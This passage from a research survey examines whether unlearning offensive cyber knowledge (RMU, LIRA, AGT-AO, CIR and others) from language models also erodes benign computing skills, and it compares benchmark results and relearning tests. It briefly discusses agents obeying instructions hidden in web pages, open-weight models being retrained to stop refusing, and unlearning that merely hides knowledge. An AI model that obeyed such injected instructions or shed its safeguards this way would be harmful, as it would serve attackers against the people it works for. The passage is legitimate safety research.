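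The method of removal may also matter. A model altered with RMU might scramble its activations when hazardous text appears in a prompt, which would leave it unable to use an attack manual. But if the scrambling spread to ordinary pages about permissions, the model couldn't use that documentation to help an engineer either. A model that was never trained on the material should still be able to read it in a prompt.

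In the basic experiment, the original and the stripped model attempt the same tasks, with and without documentation. Suppose the original solves 80 out of 100 with documentation, while the stripped model solves 20 without it and 75 with it. Access to documentation has then restored most of the skill. The researchers should run engineering and intrusion tasks separately. They should also record how long the model takes and how many commands it issues, since a slow intrusion that involves many attempts is easier to catch.

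Multiple-choice tests can't settle this. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) observes that many evaluations rely on the WMDP benchmark, whose format doesn't allow for open-ended reasoning with information the user supplies. A model could score near chance on WMDP-Cyber and still complete an intrusion if the user gave it a manual.

### Limiting what the agent may do

Some people conclude from this that developers should put the limits outside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor say that defences against misuse must lie mainly there. Rescorla advises anyone analysing an agent to treat its model as "maximally malicious" and to assume that the capabilities given to the agent are the main limit on the damage. This advice covers both an agent that makes a mistake and one that follows an attacker's instructions hidden in a web page.

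In the deployment example, the company could give an agent permission to read logs, policies and the names of secrets, but not the secrets themselves. The agent could draft the policy change, and a person would apply it. If the permissions worked as intended, the agent could do all of the diagnosis with its full knowledge of privilege escalation, but could not print the database password or give itself a new role.

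Restricting an agent's permissions can interfere with legitimate work. MITRE's *Account Discovery* recommends limiting who can look up cloud accounts, but an agent diagnosing an access problem may need that permission. An agent that provisions servers also needs permission to make changes. Rescorla says the same capabilities make agents both useful and dangerous.

A related approach is to vary access by user, as Anthropic does with its tiers for security work. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) recommends such schemes because offensive and defensive capabilities overlap so much. OpenAI checks the identity of people doing security work and offers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with additional cyber training and fewer restrictions, to those in its highest tiers. But OpenAI doesn't rely on vetting alone, and said in its 2025 post that neither restricting knowledge nor vetting users is enough by itself.

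The permissions argument also has a weakness, because the people who write permission rules make mistakes. An agent that is good at privilege escalation is the most likely to find those mistakes. The Medicare incident showed that a refusal from a system doesn't always stop an agent. So even someone who prefers to limit permissions has a reason to want agents in sensitive places to be less capable of privilege escalation, if developers could achieve this without ruining their software engineering.

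A more serious reply is that anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. A company can restrict its own agent, but not a copy running on an intruder's computer. The intruder can run the model without the provider's filters and, as Rescorla notes, retrain it to stop refusing requests, with little loss of ability. The developer can't recall a model after release. OpenAI writes in its *Cybersecurity Action Plan* that AI with advanced cyber capabilities will "almost certainly" become available worldwide.

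Supporters of removal have their strongest case here, because what the model knows is one of the few things the developer can still influence. The case is still not very strong, because the intruder can give the model documentation or train it further on the missing material, unobserved.

The reply also leaves out the permissions on the target's systems. An intruder can run their own copy of a model without limits, but they still have to get into somebody else's systems. If they take over the ordering service and it can read only one password, they get only that password. To get further, they have to find another mistake in the permissions or a flaw to exploit, however skilled the model is at finding either.

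## What happened when cyber knowledge was unlearned

Under one view, ordinary computing ability mostly survives when a developer removes cyber knowledge from a trained model; under the other, it falls along with the ability to attack. Since 2024, several groups have run versions of this experiment on small and medium-sized open models. They tested the models with questions, not operations work, so the results are about knowledge more than skill.

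### What WMDP-Cyber asks

Most of the experiments use WMDP-Cyber, the cybersecurity part of the Center for AI Safety's benchmark. It has 1,987 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so random guessing scores about 25%. The questions follow the stages of an attack. Roughly 1,240 of them are about finding flaws and preparing attacks, for example by reading source code or working out what a network packet contains. The Center emphasized these skills because writing an exploit is often the hardest part of an attack, and once someone has packaged it, people with much less skill can use it.

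The remaining questions cover exploitation (272), background knowledge (271), what intruders do after gaining access (182) and reconnaissance (20). Privilege escalation and credential theft fall mostly in the after-access category, which is 9% of the benchmark. Cloud provisioning has no category of its own. WMDP-Cyber is therefore a fairly favourable test for removal, since exploits are the part of the subject that differs most from everyday engineering.

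Some of the questions aren't about attacks. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, which introduces an unlearning method called LIRA, reports that 20 of 128 questions checked by hand tested nothing dangerous. One asked which command changes a file's permissions, and another asked how to run a job in the background.

This changes what a good result would look like. Suppose a model starts at 58% and loses exactly the dangerous knowledge. It should then guess on 108 of the 128 questions and do at least as well as before on the other 20:

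$$\frac{0.25 \times 108 + 0.58 \times 20}{128} \approx 0.30$$

A model that answered all 20 correctly would score 37%, so one that scores 25% has probably also lost, or at least stopped showing, some of the first things a Linux administrator learns.

Developers still use the benchmark to measure knowledge. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) includes it, alongside tests in which the model works on a real command line.

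### What RMU cost

The Center applied RMU, its activation-scrambling method, to three models, with offensive GitHub passages as the forget set and Wikipedia articles as the retain set. WMDP-Cyber accuracy fell from 44.0% to 28.2% on Zephyr-7B, from 49.7% to 29.0% on Yi-34B and from 52.0% to 30.8% on Mixtral-8x7B. The Center also tried three older methods on Zephyr-7B. None brought the cyber score below 35%, and all damaged general knowledge much more than RMU did.

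MMLU tests general knowledge with about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, including law and medicine. RMU lowered MMLU scores by only one or two points.

Two of MMLU's 57 subjects, college computer science and computer security, are close to the target. Each has only 100 questions. On college computer science, the three models' scores changed by −1, −6 and +3 points, which may well be chance. The drops on computer security are far too large to be chance. Zephyr-7B fell from 65% to 45%, Yi-34B from 84% to 46% and Mixtral-8x7B from 80% to 58%. All three models lost more points on ordinary computer security than on WMDP-Cyber.

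Raw points exaggerate this somewhat, because the models started higher on computer security and had further to fall. It is fairer to ask how much of a model's lead over guessing disappeared:

$$\text{share lost} = \frac{\text{before} - \text{after}}{\text{before} - 25}$$

By this measure, RMU removed 84% of Yi-34B's knowledge on WMDP-Cyber and 64% on computer security. The shares were 83% and 50% for Zephyr-7B, and 79% and 40% for Mixtral-8x7B. So RMU removed more of the targeted knowledge, but it also removed between two fifths and two thirds of the models' knowledge of ordinary security.

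The Center unlearned biology and cybersecurity together, so it is hard to attribute the small drop in MMLU to either one. But I find it hard to see how removing virology would damage answers about computer security, so I would attribute that loss to unlearning cybersecurity.

College computer science probably survived because it is further from the forget text. The Center found that Yi-34B's activations stayed roughly similar to the original model's on computing texts that it had collected but not used, which covered subjects such as databases and operating systems. Knowledge of permissions could be kept or lost, since permissions come up in writing about both operating systems and attacks.

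### How an average hides the damage

After unlearning, Yi-34B answered 38 fewer of MMLU's 100 computer security questions correctly. MMLU has 14,000 questions in total, so this lowers the overall score by less than 0.3 points. Even getting all 100 wrong would lower a model's score by less than one point.

Many researchers check for collateral loss with the overall MMLU score. *ICCU* (2026) pools all 57 subjects, and *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) uses MMLU accuracy to measure what a model keeps after cyber unlearning. The overall score can detect severe damage to a model, but not lost knowledge of something as specific as how file permissions work.

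*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* makes much the same criticism. Scrambling the whole model can reduce a score to chance, so the test of a method is whether it preserves the benign knowledge closest to what it removes. The paper adds that few developers would accept a model that was substantially worse at all computing tasks.

### Privilege escalation as a separate concept

*Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (Lang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces UNCD-Cyber, a benchmark that comes closer to the operations skills. Its attack questions follow the categories in MITRE's catalogue and include 1,338 on privilege escalation and 2,482 on credential access. Another 1,932 cover benign computing: data structures and algorithms, computer organisation, networks, and operating systems.

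The training text came from reports on real attacks, which a language model rated from 0 to 5 for offensive detail. Reports that scored 5 went into the forget set, those below 2 went into the retain set, and the rest were dropped. This separates the two sets clearly, but it excludes the mixed reports that are hardest to label.

They tried eight methods on two models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Several were versions of gradient ascent, the reversed training described earlier. Others used negative preference optimization (NPO), which also makes the forget text less likely but limits how far the model drifts from the original.

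Llama-3-8B began at 62% on the attack questions, 57% on the computing questions and 62% on MMLU. Plain gradient ascent lowered these scores to 14%, 16% and 29%, and the model could no longer write coherent text. When the researchers added ordinary training on the retain set, MMLU recovered to 60%, but the computing score recovered only to 30%, barely better than guessing. Someone who checked only MMLU would have missed this damage and judged the unlearning successful.

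Gentler methods did less harm but also removed less cyber knowledge. NPO with retain training lowered Llama-3-8B's score by 12 points on attacks and 2 points on computing. RMU lowered the attack score by only 3 points and the computing score by less than 1, perhaps because the researchers used settings that the Center had tuned for a different model.

Lang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 between accuracy on the attack questions and accuracy on the computing questions. This could mean that both sets of questions test the same skills, but a crude method that breaks the model would also produce a high correlation by lowering every score at once. Across the original Llama-3-8B and its eight altered versions, attack accuracy has a correlation of about 0.96 with computing accuracy and only about 0.5 with MMLU. With only nine data points, this is weak evidence that general breakage is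 not the whole explanation, at least for that model.

The very low scores are also odd, because a model that had simply forgotten the answers should get about 25% by guessing, not 14%. It may have given the same answer letter to every question. Or it may have been avoiding correct answers, which it could do only if it could still identify them.

To see what remained, the researchers borrowed a technique from educational testing. They treated each model, and each saved stage of its unlearning, as a student. They then estimated how well each student had mastered each concept, using the formula

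$$\hat y_{ij} = \sigma\big(f\big((\theta_i - \beta_j)\odot Q_j\big)\big)$$

where $\hat y_{ij}$ is the predicted chance that student $i$ answers question $j$ correctly. The vector $\theta_i$ holds the student's mastery of each concept, $\beta_j$ holds the question's difficulty on each concept, and $Q_j$ marks which concepts the question tests. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry, $f$ is a function that rises with mastery, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability.

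The estimates showed uneven forgetting. After gradient ascent with retain training, Llama-3-8B scored 17% on the attack questions overall but kept some proficiency in "collection" (how intruders gather data). NPO with retain training left the model's knowledge of reconnaissance largely intact.

The researchers then targeted privilege escalation. They took four versions of Llama-3-8B that still scored well above chance, extracted passages about privilege escalation from the attack reports, generated further text and unlearned it. The models' mastery of the concept fell, with what the researchers call "a slight utility degradation".

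This experiment comes closest to removing one of the operations skills. The result is moderately encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The instructions for extracting passages covered discussions of vulnerabilities and case studies as well as techniques, so the forget text could include much that administrators need. Operating systems is the only benign subject close to permissions, and it has just 319 questions.

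### Methods that report almost no loss

LIRA changes a model's answers to offensive cyber questions by changing how the model represents those questions. A classifier learns to distinguish offensive cyber questions from ordinary ones using the model's internal activations. Training then alters the model's middle layers until the classifier scores the offensive questions as ordinary, while a second loss term keeps the answers to ordinary questions unchanged. The classifier is then retrained, and the cycle repeats.

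On Gemma 2 9B, LIRA lowered WMDP-Cyber accuracy by 21.2 points, from 58% to 37%. The researchers stopped training once accuracy fell below 38%, so more training might have lowered it further. On Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell by 22.2 points. The loss on benign computing answers did not rise on either model, to the one decimal place reported.

RMU did about as well in the same comparison. It lowered WMDP-Cyber accuracy by 24.0 points on Gemma and 18.7 on Llama, also without raising the loss on computing answers. This is surprising because RMU badly damaged knowledge of computer security in the Center's experiment. The likely explanation is that the benign questions came from the Center's retain texts, on subjects such as databases and web development, and RMU had largely spared that kind of knowledge in the Center's experiment too. LIRA may also spare ordinary security knowledge, but the comparison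 didn't test this.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGTAO*, did test it, and their result is the strongest evidence so far that clean removal is possible. Their method, AGT-AO, has two parts. One handles conflicts between forgetting and keeping. Let $g_f$ be the gradient of the forget loss and $g_r$ the gradient of the retain loss. When the two point in opposing directions, a step that helps the model forget also makes it worse on the retain set, and the method adds a penalty:

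$$R = \left(\frac{1-\cos(g_f, g_r)}{2}\right)^{\gamma} \quad \text{if } g_f\cdot g_r < 0, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The penalty reaches 1 when the gradients are exactly opposed, and $\gamma$ controls its strength. The other part repeatedly changes the model's activations to counteract the forgetting, and trains the model to forget despite those changes.

On Zephyr-7B, AGT-AO lowered WMDP-Cyber accuracy from 44.0% to 25.3%. Accuracy rose from 65% to 68% on computer security, from 50% to 51% on college computer science, and from 58.1% to 58.3% on MMLU. Each subject has only 100 questions, so the two subject gains are best read as no detectable loss.

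None of the ten other methods in the same table achieved this. Gradient ascent with a term that keeps answers on the retain data close to the original model's reached 26.7% on WMDP-Cyber, but computer security fell by 33 points while MMLU fell by half a point. NPO and its variants kept computer security almost intact but barely lowered the WMDP-Cyber score. A method that projects away conflicting updates came closest, lowering WMDP-Cyber by 11.5 points and computer security by 3.

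There are reasons for caution about AGT-AO. By the reasoning in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, a Zephyr-7B that had lost only dangerous knowledge should score about 28% or more on WMDP-Cyber, because some of the questions are harmless. A score of 25.3% suggests that the model also stopped answering some of the harmless ones. Li and colleagues also describe its responses to hazardous prompts as safe refusals, and a model can refuse without having forgotten anything. One 7-billion-parameter model is also limited evidence, and Li and colleagues say they still need to test larger ones.

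Two other methods have little reported loss of general knowledge, but no reported scores on neighbouring computing subjects. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects a model's activations while it runs, without changing its parameters. On Zephyr-7B, this lowered the WMDP-Cyber score from 43.1% to 26.5% and the MMLU score from 58.9% to 58.1%.

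Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, tried to remove individual facts more precisely. They start from the observation that there are many ways to make a model less likely to say that Paris is the capital of France, such as damaging its grasp of the word "capital". In their example, unlearning this fact also unlearned that Madrid is the capital of Spain, 84% as strongly. Their method, CIR, tries to avoid this as follows:

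1. Run the forget text through the model, recording the activations and gradients that enter each of the modules thought to store knowledge.
2. Find the patterns that many of the passages share. These are the average and the main directions of variation, 24 for activations and 36 for gradients.
3. Subtract the shared patterns, which are probably too general to be the target.
4. Change the parameters using only what is left.

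The researchers used CIR to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B. For the forget set, they wrote three simple sentences for each of 203 selected WMDP-Cyber questions. They stopped unlearning as soon as the model's loss on Wikipedia text rose by 0.1%.

The table gives changes in percentage points. "Target" means WMDP-Cyber, except in the rows for Lang and colleagues, where it means UNCD-Cyber. "General knowledge" means MMLU unless otherwise noted in the cell.

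| Experiment | Model and method | Target | Computer security | Other computing | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | Zephyr-7B, RMU | −15.8 | −20 | −1 | −1.0 |
| Center for AI Safety | Yi-34B, RMU | −20.7 | −38 | −6 | −2.0 |
| Center for AI Safety | Mixtral-8x7B, RMU | −21.2 | −22 | +3 | −1.1 |
| Lang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, gradient ascent with retain training | −45.2 | Not measured | −27.0 | −2.4 |
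| Lang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, NPO with retain training | −11.9 | Not measured | −1.9 | −2.2 |
| Lang and colleagues | Mistral-7B, NPO with retain training | −31.7 | Not measured | −14.6 | −16.3 |
| *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* | Gemma 2 9B, LIRA | −21.2 | Not measured | Accuracy not measured; no rise in loss | +0.1 |
| *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* | Llama 3.1 8B, LIRA | −22.2 | Not measured | Accuracy not measured; no rise in loss | +3.1 |
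| Li and colleagues | Zephyr-7B, AGT-AO | −18.7 | +3 | +1 | +0.2 |
| *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* | Zephyr-7B, redirected activations | −16.6 | Not measured | Not measured | −0.9 |
| Sondej and Yang | Llama-3.1-8B, CIR | Given as a ratio, after retraining | Not measured | Not measured | MMLU not measured; Wikipedia loss up by about 0.1% at most |

The column for computer security has the most gaps, and it is also where the Center found the largest losses.

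### Hidden knowledge and relearning

A small collateral loss can mean that the method removed very little. Redirecting activations is the clearest example. It brought WMDP-Cyber accuracy close to chance and lowered MMLU by less than one point, but it didn't change any parameters, so the model still contained all its knowledge of attacks.

Suppose a model uses the same knowledge to diagnose a "permission denied" error and to spot a sudo rule that an intruder could abuse. A developer trains it to produce nonsense whenever a question sounds like an attack. Its attack score drops to chance and its engineering score doesn't change. This shows only that the two kinds of question sound different, not that the two skills are separate. Erasing the shared knowledge would have left the model unable to diagnose the error too.

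Something like this may have happened with the better-known methods. The Center changed only three layers of each model and conceded that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". It did find some evidence of a deeper change, since simple classifiers trained on the altered models' activations found the right answers only slightly more often than chance. But when it trained an unlearned Mistral-7B further on the cyber forget set, the WMDP-Cyber score recovered. LIRA's paper likewise warns that the model may still hold the knowledge in a form it can't express, and that the method doesn't stop someone who can train the model further.

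A weakness of the Center's relearning test is that training on the forget set might teach the material afresh. Sondej and Yang used a stricter test, retraining each model on some facts from the same field and testing it on others. If the model recovers facts that weren't in the new training, those facts must have survived the unlearning in some form.

In 50 unlearning runs, the damage to general knowledge predicted how much of the forgotten knowledge retraining restored. Retraining could undo forgetting that occurred after the loss on retain text had risen by 0.1%, but earlier forgetting lasted. The proposed explanation is that a method that harms general knowledge lowers the score by breaking something the facts depend on, which further training in the same field repairs. If so, a large collateral loss doesn't show that the knowledge was deeply removed. The heavy losses under gradient ascent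 may therefore be due more to a clumsy method than to overlap between the skills.

When the researchers held older methods to the same 0.1% limit, none lowered accuracy by more than one point. They therefore allowed those methods to do more damage, up to a 3% rise in loss for cybersecurity, and compared the accuracy reductions that remained after retraining. The longer version of the paper claims a reduction over 30 times greater than the best older method's, for biology and cybersecurity together, but the NeurIPS conference abstract of *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* gives 30 times for biology and 6 times for cybersecurity. The figure of 6 is safer to use here. Either ratio can sound more impressive than it is, because the older methods' reductions were so small after retraining.

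Li and colleagues also ran relearning tests, in which AGT-AO held up better than the alternatives. But those tests used facts about fictional authors, which are unconnected to the rest of what a model knows. It is still unknown whether AGT-AO's cyber result would survive retraining, and that is the test I would most like to see.

Hiding the knowledge may still be enough to stop most users if a company keeps the model's weights private. It would help less with an open-weight model, or with an agent whose task never sounds like an attack.

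CIR is the best evidence that knowledge can be removed lastingly with little harm to a model's other abilities, but it removed only a set of facts. It leaves intact whatever many passages have in common. Working out how a limited cloud role could lead to administrator rights probably depends mostly on that kind of general knowledge, so a model could lose all 203 facts and still be able to do it.

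## Whether shared structure inside the model causes the damage

RMU damages a model's knowledge of ordinary computer security. This could be because that knowledge is entangled with knowledge of attacks inside the model, or because RMU is imprecise. Researchers can improve the method, but a developer can do little to change a model's structure after training it.

In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested whether shared structure causes the damage by changing the model while keeping the data and methods fixed. Comparing methods on one model can't answer that question, because the model's structure stays the same.

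### Six models with different degrees of separation

They trained six small models, each with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia articles sorted by a topic classifier. Biology, with about 3.7% of the tokens, was the forget set. Medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment were adjacent knowledge, and everything else was the retain set.

To separate biology from the rest, the researchers used a training technique called selective gradient masking. In each of a model's 16 layers they reserved a small part for biology: 1 of the 32 attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 units that process each token by itself. Training then depended on the article:

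- On a biology article, only the reserved parameters changed.
- On a random tenth of the other articles, the reserved part was off, so the rest of the model learned to manage without it.
- On the remaining articles, the whole model trained as usual.

One model had no masking, and the others used it for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. The researchers used masking only to produce models with different degrees of entanglement, so they never deleted the reserved part afterwards.

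To check that the masking had worked, the researchers ran articles through each model and averaged the final layer's activations over each article, which gave one point per article. They then compared the biology points with the retain points using three measures. One compares the spread within each group with the gap between the groups, and the other two are standard statistical distances. By all three measures, biology moved away from the retain points as masking increased. Most of the change came between 40% and 60% masking, so the suite is three mixed models and three separated ones rather than an even scale. Adjacent and retain articles also drifted apart, but three to four times less. The researchers suspect this happened because adjacent articles contain some unlabelled biology.

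They then unlearned biology from all six models with RMU and two other methods. *Weighted gradient ascent* reverses training on the forget set, concentrating on the tokens the model predicts most confidently, and trains normally on the retain set. *Weight divergence regularization* trains on the retain set while pushing the parameters as far as possible from their starting values.

Wybitul and colleagues compared the models at the same amount of forgetting, a rise of 0.4 in the loss on biology text. A rise of that size cuts the probability a model assigns to the correct next token by about a third, on a geometric average. The table shows how much smaller the damage was in the most separated models than in the model with no masking.

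| Method | Damage to retained knowledge | Damage to adjacent knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| Weight divergence regularization | About 1.3 times lower, with overlapping error ranges | Lower, with overlapping error ranges |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear difference |

Adjacent knowledge was the hardest case because it was closest to biology and none of the methods trained on adjacent articles to protect it directly. Separation still helped under weighted gradient ascent. Under RMU, the damage was too small for the researchers to rank the models, but they do not conclude that separation made no difference. This gap is unfortunate because the Center for AI Safety found damage to adjacent knowledge when it used RMU on cybersecurity.

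Earlier studies could not rule out that one forget set caused more damage than another because its text was harder to unlearn. This study used the same text and methods for every model, so the difference in damage between models must come from how they were trained.

Entanglement alone may not explain the difference, since the researchers acknowledge that masking may have changed other properties of the models too. One likely property is the location of biology knowledge, which masking also concentrates in a few parameters. Gradient ascent may have done less harm because more of its changes were to those parameters.

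The experiment also somewhat supports the explanation that blunt methods cause the damage. RMU damaged retained knowledge about a hundred times less than weight divergence regularization did. On this measure, the choice of method mattered much more than the degree of separation, though RMU may have hidden the biology knowledge more than removed it.

For operations skills, the result is mainly a reason to take entanglement seriously. A model of this size trained on Wikipedia can't debug a server, and the researchers measured how well it predicted text, not whether it could perform tasks. Biology is also relatively easy to remove because it has its own vocabulary and most articles on history or geography don't depend on it. Permissions come up throughout writing about computing, so the damage to chemistry and medicine is probably a better guide to the effect on software engineering than the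 damage to Wikipedia as a whole.

The factor of 4 also excludes any ability that a model lost through masking, because the researchers measured each model against its own performance before unlearning.

### How damage reaches neighbouring knowledge

*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) studies the problem in models simple enough to analyse exactly. One of them is linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each feature of an example by a weight and adding up the results. Suppose a developer takes one step of reversed training on an example $x_f$. The prediction for another example, $x_q$, then changes by

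$$\Delta = \eta\, e_f\,(x_f \cdot x_q)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step and $e_f$ is the model's current error on $x_f$. The last term measures how much the two examples have in common. An example with an overlap of 0.9 moves nine times as far as one with an overlap of 0.1, and an example with no overlap doesn't move at all.

In this simple case, both explanations are right. The overlap determines where damage can occur, but the developer's crude step causes it. The paper counts a loss as collateral only if retraining without the forgotten data would have avoided it, so by definition a better method could have avoided it.

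Language models show a similar pattern. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) unlearned 100 small sets of Wikipedia passages on ten subjects. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. With gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose 5.2-fold on the targeted passages, 3.8-fold on other passages about the same subject and 2.4-fold on passages about different subjects. The order was the same for every model and method they tried, but two gentler methods did less damage, raising perplexity at most 1.65-fold even on the targeted passages.

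These ratios may overstate how much knowledge the model lost. On multiple-choice questions about the passages, gradient ascent lowered accuracy by 9.3 points for the forget set. Accuracy fell only slightly more for passages on the same subject (3.6 points) than for those on other subjects (2.9 points).

Su and colleagues could also predict much of the damage in advance. For gradient ascent on Llama, measurements of the texts, such as how similar the two sets were, explained between 57% and 71% of the variation in damage on a subject the predictor had not been trained on. A developer could run the same kind of check on reports of privilege escalation and administrators' manuals before changing a model.

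*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) also finds that damage concentrates near the forget set, so it proposes drawing more of the retain examples from that neighbourhood. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tries to change the structure itself by pushing the representations of forget text away from those of retain text. This lowered one measure of entanglement by up to 88%, and doing it before unlearning made an ordinary unlearning method work better. The result complements the Wikipedia experiment by suggesting that developers can separate some knowledge in a model they have already trained.

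The effect of shared structure also depends on the unlearning method. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, scored questions about Harry Potter and American senators by how well connected the people and things they mentioned were in the source texts. Before unlearning, models were more likely to answer the well-connected questions correctly. This relationship was weaker but still present after a method that taught the models generic answers. It reversed after gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting on retain text, and the best-connected facts became the least likely to survive. The correlations were modest, and the scores came from the texts, not from inside the models, but the results suggest that entangled knowledge may not always be the hardest to remove.

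### When the target is code

Unlearning could harm a model's coding more than its factual recall, since one misplaced symbol can stop a program from running. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code*, tested this on CodeLlama-7B. They trained the model to memorise 100 code files, then tried to remove the files with four standard methods. The methods achieved about 90% forgetting, but the model lost more than 60% of its performance on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Some of the altered models refused to write code, repeated one common token or produced programs with broken syntax.

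The researchers attribute the damage to the strict rules of code, but none of the four methods trained on a retain set. Gradient ascent makes a particular continuation less likely without specifying what the model should write instead. The researchers' own method, PROD, specifies the alternatives. If the model gives the next token of a memorised file a probability of 60%, and two alternatives 30% and 10%, PROD trains it towards 0%, 75% and 25%. This removes the memorised token but keeps the alternatives in proportion. On four models, PROD preserved much more programming ability at a similar level of forgetting. The methods therefore caused much of the original damage.

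PROD also had the best balance of forgetting and coding ability in a test that used 1,916 examples of insecure code. That test is only loosely related to removing operations skills, because a model that has stopped writing a common flaw may still know how to exploit it.

Liu, He and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at neighbouring knowledge in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*. They tested eight methods for stopping three code models from using deprecated functions, which are still in a software library but which its maintainers advise programmers to replace. They used only examples in which the model had suggested the old function.

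Gradient difference, another name for gradient ascent with retain training, gave the best balance. On Qwen2.5-Coder, it reduced the share of completions containing the old function from 33.5% to 5.4%. Afterward, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2 each solved one fewer HumanEval problem, and DeepSeek-Coder solved one more.

The researchers measured the effect on related functions in two ways. In the first, they gave the models the same unfinished code again and counted how many of the other functions they had originally suggested still appeared. After gradient difference, 37% still appeared for Qwen2.5-Coder, 48% for StarCoder2 and 22% for DeepSeek-Coder. The models chose their completions partly at random, so even an unchanged model would not repeat all its earlier suggestions, and the researchers don't report how many it would repeat. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing methods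 than for measuring the total loss. On Qwen2.5-Coder, plain gradient ascent left 21%, well below the 37% for gradient difference.

The other measure used similar code that involved neither the old function nor its replacement. This time the models answered without random sampling, so an unchanged model would score 100%. After gradient difference, Qwen2.5-Coder chose the same function as before in 95% of cases, StarCoder2 in 85% and DeepSeek-Coder in 76%. A different choice can still be correct, because code often has several good continuations. But DeepSeek-Coder changed nearly a quarter of its choices without any loss on HumanEval, so a general programming test can miss changes close to the target, much as MMLU missed the damage to computer security.

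On Qwen2.5-Coder, HumanEval scores after unlearning ranged from 0.6% to 53% depending on the method, although the model and the functions to forget were the same. Limiting changes to particular layers did not prevent the damage. An editing method called AdaLoRA-L changed only the layers that seemed most important for each function. It was very good at making the models use the modern replacements, but their HumanEval scores fell by an average of 90%.

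In this comparison, PROD did worse than gradient difference at both forgetting and preserving HumanEval scores. One plausible reason is that Liu and colleagues built an unusually relevant retain set, made of acceptable completions the model had written for the same unfinished code. If so, good examples close to the target may help more than a sophisticated forgetting objective.

### Avoiding shared structure while the model runs

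*UNBIND*, the method that removes memorised code without altering any parameters, has to solve two problems at each token. A detector first estimates whether the model is in the middle of reproducing target code. If the estimate is high enough, the method pushes the activations in a direction that makes the next memorised token less likely:

$$h' = h - \kappa\, m(h)\, a(h)\, v$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at one layer and $h'$ is the altered list. The detector responds with strength $a(h)$, and the gate $m(h)$ is 1 when $a(h)$ passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. The vector $v$ is the direction of the push, and $\kappa$ sets its strength.

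The researchers also tried applying the push at every token. In three of their four tests, the models solved none of the 378 problems in MBPP+, a benchmark of basic Python programming, and in the fourth they solved 37. Pushing in that direction evidently disrupts ordinary programming as well as the memorised files. With the gate, the damage nearly disappeared. The loss on related code rose by at most 0.5% on Qwen2.5-Coder, although it rose by about 2.5% in one of the CodeLlama tests.

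This is good evidence that shared structure doesn't always lead to collateral loss. But the method works by leaving that structure alone most of the time, and it needs a target the detector can recognise. The targets were particular programs the models had learned in a recent round of extra training. Someone using a cloud role that can be abused writes ordinary commands, so it is not obvious what a detector would look for.

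### Removing all coding and keeping arithmetic

Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal and Release*, tried to remove a whole skill, coding, from Llama 3 8B. They had the model write its own coding examples, trained a small add-on on them, and subtracted the add-on from the model's parameters. To repair the damage this caused, they trained another add-on on arithmetic problems and added it. A final subtraction removed the remaining coding ability.

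The model's score on MBPP, the shorter version of the Python test, fell from 69.3% to 0.3%. Its score on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, fell from 74.4% to 65.1%. Mistral 7B's coding score fell from 52.6% to zero, while its arithmetic score rose from 37.6% to 44.1%.

The arithmetic scores make the separation look cleaner than it was, because the retain set was GSM8K's own training problems and GSM8K was also the test for collateral loss. On Llama, the first subtraction lowered the arithmetic score by about 15 points, and training on the retain set then restored some of them. That training also raised the coding score from 5.3% to 10.6%, although it included no new programming examples, which suggests shared structure. But RMU reduced Llama's coding score to 20.6% with no loss of arithmetic, so a large part of the coding performance could be removed without harming arithmetic.

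In an earlier study, *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li, Sun and Weng (2025) used a simpler kind of separation. They found neurons in a small model that responded to both code and numbers, but Llama 3 8B's activations for programming questions formed a different cluster from those for arithmetic questions. Their better method draws a boundary around the unwanted skill's cluster and stops the model from answering any question that falls inside, which is closer to refusal than to forgetting. For most skills, this cut performance on the target skill by over 80% and on anything else by less than 10%.

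### Whether broad domains come apart more easily

The main results don't fit very well with the idea that broad domains such as coding and arithmetic are easy to separate, while neighbouring pieces of code knowledge are not.

| Experiment | What the method removed | Effect close to the target | Effect further away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder | Old functions: 33.5% to 5.4% of completions | Same function as before in 95% of similar code | One fewer HumanEval problem |
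| Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-Coder | Old functions: 30.2% to 2.0% of completions | Same function as before in 76% of similar code | One more HumanEval problem |
| *UNBIND*, Qwen2.5-Coder | Reproduction of target code down by 97–99% | Loss on related code up by at most 0.5% | At most six fewer MBPP+ problems |
| Xie and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | Coding: 69.3% to 0.3% | Not measured | Arithmetic down by 9.3 points |
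| Xie and colleagues, Mistral 7B | Coding: 52.6% to 0% | Not measured | Arithmetic up by 6.5 points |

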